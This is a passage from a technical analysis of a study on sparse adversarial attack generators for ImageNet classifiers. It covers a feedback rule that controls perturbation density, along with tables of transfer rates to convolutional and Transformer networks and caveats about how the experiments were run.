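The test also includes a third generator, GPG, alongside TSAA and EGS-TSSA. Jiang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient perturbation guidance for boosting sparse adversarial attack transferability* (2026). Like TSAA, GPG outputs a mask and a set of proposed colour changes, but it is also trained to make those changes resemble the perturbations that PGD, an iterated gradient attack, produces for particular classes. PGD normally changes nearly every pixel, so GPG in effect imitates a dense attack and then masks most of it out.

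For the ordinary versions, Song and Jung followed Jiang and colleagues' training schedule of 15 epochs, or passes through the training images. For the first three, the penalty weight λ was zero, so the generator could change any number of pixels without penalty. For the next nine, a fixed λ reduced the density and held it roughly steady. For the last three, they reset λ by hand to bring the density close to 10%, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.00021 for GPG and cutting it to a quarter of its previous value for EGS-TSSA.

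Transfer rose mainly in the epochs without a penalty and dropped while the density was falling. It recovered little afterwards, even though more than half of the training remained.

GPG's final adjustment gives an idea of how much transfer falls when density is reduced. Between epochs 12 and 13, its density fell from 15.44% to 11.95%, a relative drop of 23%, and its mean transfer to the ten victims fell from 24.65% to 19.93%, a relative drop of 19%.

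### The feedback rule

With DFC, the first two epochs have no penalty, and the rule below then sets λ at the end of each epoch. Let ρₜ be the mean density during epoch t and ρ* the goal, here 10%:

eₜ = (ρₜ − ρ*) / ρ*

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − c) · vₜ + κ · eₜ

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + vₜ₊₁)

The error e measures how far the density is from the goal, and v is the amount added to λ. The gain κ sets the scale of the adjustments. The damping c, above 0 and at most 1, determines how much of the previous adjustment carries over: none at c = 1 and half at c = 0.5.

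The density ρₜ is the number of pixels that change once the mask is binary. The generator still trains on the usual penalty, and ρₜ affects only the penalty's weight.

For GPG, the starting values were λ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0001 and v = 0. Suppose c = 0.5 and the density in the first four epochs with a penalty is 30%, 12%, 6% and 5% (made-up figures). In units of 0.0001, the rule gives:

| Density | Error e | Adjustment v | New λ |
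| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 6% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | 4.0 |

In the third row, the density is already below 10%, but λ still rises because half of the previous adjustment carries over. The real runs behaved similarly. With c = 0.5, GPG's density fell to between 4% and 5% and then climbed back. With c = 1, it stayed within one percentage point of the goal from epoch 8 on.

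The rule also tightens faster than it relaxes, because the error ranges from −1 when no pixels change to 9 when every pixel changes.

The starting λ still needs some tuning. At 0.0001, TSAA's density collapsed to zero and the generator lost what it had learned in training without the penalty, so Song and Jung lowered TSAA's starting λ to 0.00005. They set κ to the largest power of ten that does not exceed the starting λ, so halving the starting λ made κ ten times smaller. A density of 30% after the first penalised epoch would triple GPG's λ but raise TSAA's by only 40%.

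### Transfer to convolutional networks

All the perturbations in the test come from ResNet-50 with ε = 10. The generators ran on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the single-image attacks on 5,000 of them.

| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Wide ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | EfficientNet-B6 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
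| PGD₀ | 10.00% | 100% | 29.27% | 23.54% | 10.09% | 10.09% | 20.94% | 18.78% |
| Sparse-PGD, masked pixels only | 9.99% | 99.95% | 22.59% | 18.35% | 8.16% | 6.93% | 16.25% | 14.46% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 9.99% | 99.95% | 32.99% | 26.08% | 10.39% | 9.93% | 21.98% | 20.27% |
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100% | 18.24% | 15.53% | 9.74% | 9.04% | 15.83% | 13.67% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100% | 24.40% | 19.83% | 9.80% | 9.01% | 14.95% | 15.60% |
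| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 32.30% | 28.71% | 12.22% | 13.47% | 39.45% | 25.23% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 84.63% | 75.33% | 59.13% | 19.15% | 11.92% | 38.60% | 40.83% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 54.73% | 35.80% | 13.50% | 18.44% | 42.49% | 32.99% |
| GPG with DFC | 10.82% | 83.12% | 73.75% | 62.90% | 22.41% | 13.52% | 37.89% | 42.09% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 35.36% | 32.16% | 16.32% | 17.75% | 44.63% | 29.24% |
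| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.89% | 87.54% | 39.41% | 34.53% | 13.60% | 14.99% | 45.13% | 29.54% |

The best single-image attack was the version of Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD that adjusts the proposed changes for all pixels, but it transferred less well than any of the generators.

DFC raised TSAA's mean transfer by 15.6 points and GPG's by 9.1. Each generator changed about 440 fewer pixels per image with DFC, so the gains cannot come from changing more pixels.

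But the gains vary widely between victim networks. More than half of TSAA's gain comes from Wide ResNet-50, the victim most similar to the source network, since it is the same network with wider layers. Without Wide ResNet-50, the mean rises from 23.5% to 32.2% for TSAA and from 27.6% to 34.2% for GPG. Most of the remaining gain comes from DenseNet-161. Transfer to Inception-v3 and VGG-16 falls slightly for TSAA and by almost five points for GPG.

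### The DenseNet-161 discrepancy

The DenseNet-161 figures need particular caution, because the re-run of TSAA did much worse on that network than the original had. Both generators used ResNet-50 as the source, the same bound and nearly the same density:

| Generator | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean of the three victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
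| TSAA, He and colleagues | 10.52% | 72.90% | 9.20% | 39.48% | 51.18% | 33.3% |
| TSAA, Song and Jung | 10.86% | 75.41% | 13.47% | 39.45% | 28.71% | 27.2% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 84.63% | 11.92% | 38.60% | 59.13% | 36.6% |

The two versions of TSAA have almost the same results on VGG-16 but differ by 22 points on DenseNet-161. Their test images differed, but easier or harder images would probably have changed the results on all the victim models, not just one. Their training schedules also differed.

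A more likely reason is that a generator can learn any of several patterns that fool ResNet-50 about equally well, and that some of these fool DenseNet-161 much better than others. Like TSAA with DFC, the original TSAA did relatively well on DenseNet-161 and poorly on Inception-v3. If chance strongly affects which pattern a generator learns, some of DFC's apparent benefit may be luck. DFC's advantage on these three victims is 9.3 points over the re-run but only 3.3 over the original TSAA.

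Some evidence suggests that luck does not explain the whole difference. Three runs of GPG with different damping values ended with mean transfer between 27.7% and 29.9% over the ten victims, compared with 21.0% for ordinary GPG. But the three runs share a random seed, and there is only one ordinary run to compare them with. Repeating both kinds of training with several seeds would show whether the difference is due to luck.

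### Transfer to Transformers

The same perturbations did far less to the five vision Transformers:

| Attack | ViT-Small | DeiT-Small | TNT-Small | Swin-Tiny | Twins-Small | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 6.49% | 4.69% | 7.76% | 7.57% | 8.13% | 6.93% |
| TSAA | 9.77% | 4.68% | 7.21% | 8.06% | 7.66% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with DFC | 16.22% | 9.95% | 19.20% | 7.48% | 10.41% | 12.65% |
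| GPG | 8.78% | 5.60% | 10.49% | 9.43% | 11.12% | 9.08% |
| GPG with DFC | 16.81% | 9.64% | 23.58% | 7.49% | 9.70% | 13.45% |

DFC produced larger relative gains here than on the convolutional networks, 69% for TSAA and 48% for GPG, but the absolute gains were only about five and four points. Ordinary TSAA barely beat the best single-image attack, so it kept little of the advantage it had on convolutional networks.

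Rates this low are also hard to interpret without a control. Some images lie so close to a victim's decision boundary that random changes of the same size might flip the label, and Song and Jung did not measure how many.

### A limit on every image

A generator can perturb 10% of pixels on average and still exceed 10% on many images, for instance by changing more pixels in those that are harder to attack.

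In a stricter test, an attack counted as a success only if it fooled the victim and stayed within the limit on that particular image. The single-image attacks ran separately for each limit. In the table, the rates are means over all ten victims, and the second column gives the rates without a limit on individual images, at the densities listed earlier:

| Attack | No limit per image | At most 10% | At most 11% | At most 12% |
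| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD₀ | 12.8% | 12.82% | 13.12% | 13.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 13.6% | 13.60% | 14.25% | 14.81% |
| TSAA | 16.4% | 6.41% | 8.94% | 11.41% |
| TSAA with DFC | 26.7% | 15.72% | 19.25% | 22.19% |
| GPG | 21.0% | 7.95% | 10.81% | 13.51% |
| GPG with DFC | 27.8% | 13.74% | 16.82% | 19.63% |
| EGS-TSSA | 19.1% | 9.48% | 11.57% | 13.43% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 19.0% | 8.96% | 11.16% | 13.30% |

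The 10% limit doesn't change the success rates of the two single-image attacks, because they already met it on every image. Without DFC, TSAA and GPG lose more than 60% of their successes and fall behind the single-image attacks. With DFC, both generators beat Sparse-PGD at the 10% limit. TSAA has the clearer lead, while GPG is ahead by only 0.14 percentage points, or about seven images in 5,000.

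The test counts a perturbation with a density of 10.5% on a 224×224 image as a failure, even though removing about 250 pixels would bring it within the 10% limit and the classifier might still mislabel the image. Many perturbations seem to be just over the limit, since TSAA's success rate nearly doubles when the limit rises from 10% to 12%. An attacker could remove the pixels with the lowest mask values until the perturbation met the limit, but Song and Jung did not try this. They instead propose changing the training so that the feedback follows the denser perturbations rather than the mean.

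DFC could raise the strict rate just by lowering the density, which puts more images within the limit. To separate this effect from improvements in the perturbations themselves, Song and Jung split the gain into two parts, one from changes in whether an image meets the limit and the other from changes in whether it fools the victim. If DFC brings an image within the limit and also makes it fool the victim, each part gets half the credit.

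The first part was 3.8 points for TSAA and 2.6 for GPG. The second part, which came from perturbations that worked better on the same images, was 5.5 and 3.2 points, more than half of the improvement for both. Where TSAA met the limit only with DFC, its success rate rose from 18.2% to 33.6% even though it changed fewer pixels than without DFC.

### Transfer at different densities

Song and Jung saved GPG after each epoch and measured its density and mean transfer to the ten victims, which allows comparisons at matching densities:

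| Training | Epoch | Density | Mean transfer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 15.44% | 24.65% |
| DFC, c = 0.25 | 13 | 15.58% | 31.70% |
| Fixed penalty | 15 | 11.69% | 21.03% |
| DFC, c = 0.5 | 15 | 10.82% | 27.76% |
| DFC, c = 0.5 | 9 | 7.05% | 23.61% |
| DFC, c = 0.5 | 6 | 4.18% | 17.07% |

At a pixel density of about 15.5%, the generator with DFC transferred seven points better than the ordinary one. At 7.05%, it did nearly as well as the ordinary one at more than twice the density. Even at 4.18%, or about 2,100 pixels per image, its mean transfer was higher than that of the single-image attacks that changed 10% of the pixels.

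The number of perturbed pixels still matters within a run. With c = 0.5, transfer rose by ten percentage points between epochs 6 and 11 as density recovered from 4.18% to 9.91%. The extra training could account for part of this rise, but the run with c = 0.25 suggests that density also contributed. In that run, density overshot the target and reached 15.58%. It then fell to 12.63% over the last two epochs, and transfer fell from 31.70% to 29.91% despite the further training.

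A deep cut in density followed by regrowth does not seem to be essential. With c = 1, the density stayed above 8% from epoch 6 onward, and the generator ended with almost the same transfer rate as with c = 0.5. In all three DFC runs, λ falls again after the density drops below the goal. Song and Jung suggest that this lets the generator make up for useful pixels it has discarded. With a fixed λ, it keeps exchanging pixels under the same pressure.

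### Restoring discarded pixels

From one epoch to the next, ordinary GPG stopped changing 31% to 44% of its pixels and switched to others. The experiment with restored pixels, described earlier for ordinary GPG, also covered the runs with DFC. The experiment is possible because the generator proposes a colour change for every pixel, including those the mask leaves out. The random pixels used for comparison were in neither of the two successive masks.

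The results after the last epoch were:

| Training | Density before | Transfer before | Density after adding pixels | Gain from restored pixels | Gain from random pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 11.69% | 21.03% | 16.06% | +6.33 points | +0.90 points |
| DFC, c = 0.25 | 12.63% | 29.91% | 18.33% | +3.53 points | −0.43 points |
| DFC, c = 0.5 | 10.82% | 27.76% | 16.91% | +3.30 points | −0.49 points |
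| DFC, c = 1 | 10.19% | 27.72% | 14.51% | +3.42 points | −0.25 points |

The restored and random pixels are equal in number, so the difference between their gains comes from where the pixels are and what colour changes the generator outputs there. For ordinary GPG, that difference was at least 4.7 points in all ten epochs tested and peaked at 7.6 points in epoch 13, just after the increase in λ forced the density down. With DFC, it never exceeded 4.1 points, although those runs sometimes replaced up to two thirds of their pixels in one epoch.

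Song and Jung do not give the source success rate after restoring the discarded pixels, so it is unknown whether those pixels were redundant on ResNet-50. With those pixels restored, ordinary GPG reached a transfer rate of 27.4% at a density of 16.1%, slightly less than GPG with DFC (c = 0.5) achieved at a density of 10.8%.

Adding random pixels lowered transfer in every DFC run at every epoch tested, by 0.25 to 0.89 points. But in the linear example, an extra pixel helps transfer on average as long as the two models' weights are positively correlated, because the attacker chooses the direction of every change to work against the source model. A generator may not do this for pixels outside its mask, because when a pixel's mask value is close to zero, its proposed colour change hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

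This limits what we can infer about dense attacks from the harmful pixels. A dense generator trains the colour change at every pixel, so its extra changes may be much more useful than those a sparse generator computes but never applies. Testing this would require removing pixels from a trained dense perturbation instead of adding them to a sparse one.

### Why the block mask stops helping

Ming and colleagues' block mask improved TSAA under a fixed penalty but makes it worse with DFC. On the convolutional networks, TSAA with DFC reaches a mean transfer rate of 40.83% without the mask and 29.54% with it (EGS-TSSA).

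The mask contributes less with DFC partly because some of its earlier benefit came from lowering density, which DFC does by itself. Under the strict 10% limit, the mask had raised TSAA's rate by 3.07 points, and 2.14 of those points came from more perturbations meeting the limit. The mask increased the share that met it from 37.4% to 48.9%.

The mask also fixes where the generator can make changes. It depends only on the clean image and ResNet-50, so it stays the same when λ changes. When DFC relaxes the penalty, TSAA can perturb new pixels anywhere in the image, while EGS-TSSA can perturb only those in the kept blocks.

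To see what the mask removes, Song and Jung tested EGS-TSSA's perturbations before and after applying it. They also restored the pixels discarded since the previous epoch, as in the GPG experiment, and averaged the results over epochs 7 to 14:

| Training | Before the block mask | After the block mask | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 22.44% | 17.19% | 5.25 points |
| DFC | 25.36% | 16.74% | 8.62 points |

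DFC made the full set of proposed changes more effective, but the advantage disappeared when the mask deleted all changes outside the kept blocks. The researchers conclude that the improvement lay outside those blocks.

However, the comparison does not hold the number of pixels constant. The mask deletes pixels as well as restricting their location, and it may have deleted more from the DFC version. Removing equal numbers of pixels from inside and outside the kept blocks would show how much of the loss comes from location.

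DFC raised EGS-TSSA's success rate on ResNet-50, the source model, from 76.81% to 87.54%, but raised mean transfer to the convolutional networks by only 0.3 points. The generator evidently learned better ways to fool ResNet-50 within the kept blocks, but these worked hardly any better on other classifiers. Regions that matter to ResNet-50 may not be the best places to attack a different network, at least when the generator would otherwise be free to perturb any region.

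### No dense generator for comparison

Song and Jung used one source model, one dataset and one density goal. Their results with ResNet-50 as the source may not hold for other models, since transfer patterns were quite different in earlier experiments that used TSAA and EGS-TSSA with Inception-v3 as the source. The 10% goal is also far below the 39.26% density at which He and colleagues found TSAA competitive with dense generators. At 14.47% density, TSAA's mean transfer rate in their experiment was 41.6%, about half that of the dense attacks. DFC's rates of 40.83% and 42.09% are close to this, though the source and most of the victim models are different.

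The test includes no dense attack. Song and Jung train each generator without a penalty on changed pixels for only two or three epochs, then reduce the density of its perturbations. The fall in transfer during that reduction is therefore measured against a partly trained generator. A generator fully trained without the penalty might have transferred better, in which case sparsity reduces transfer by more than the training curves suggest.

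Training the same generators for all 15 epochs with λ = 0 would provide the missing baseline. DFC could then train other generators towards target densities of, say, 20%, 40% and 60%, with the same architecture, images and victim models. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether results differ more between densities than between seeds. Variation between runs is a serious concern because of the 22-point discrepancy on DenseNet-161.
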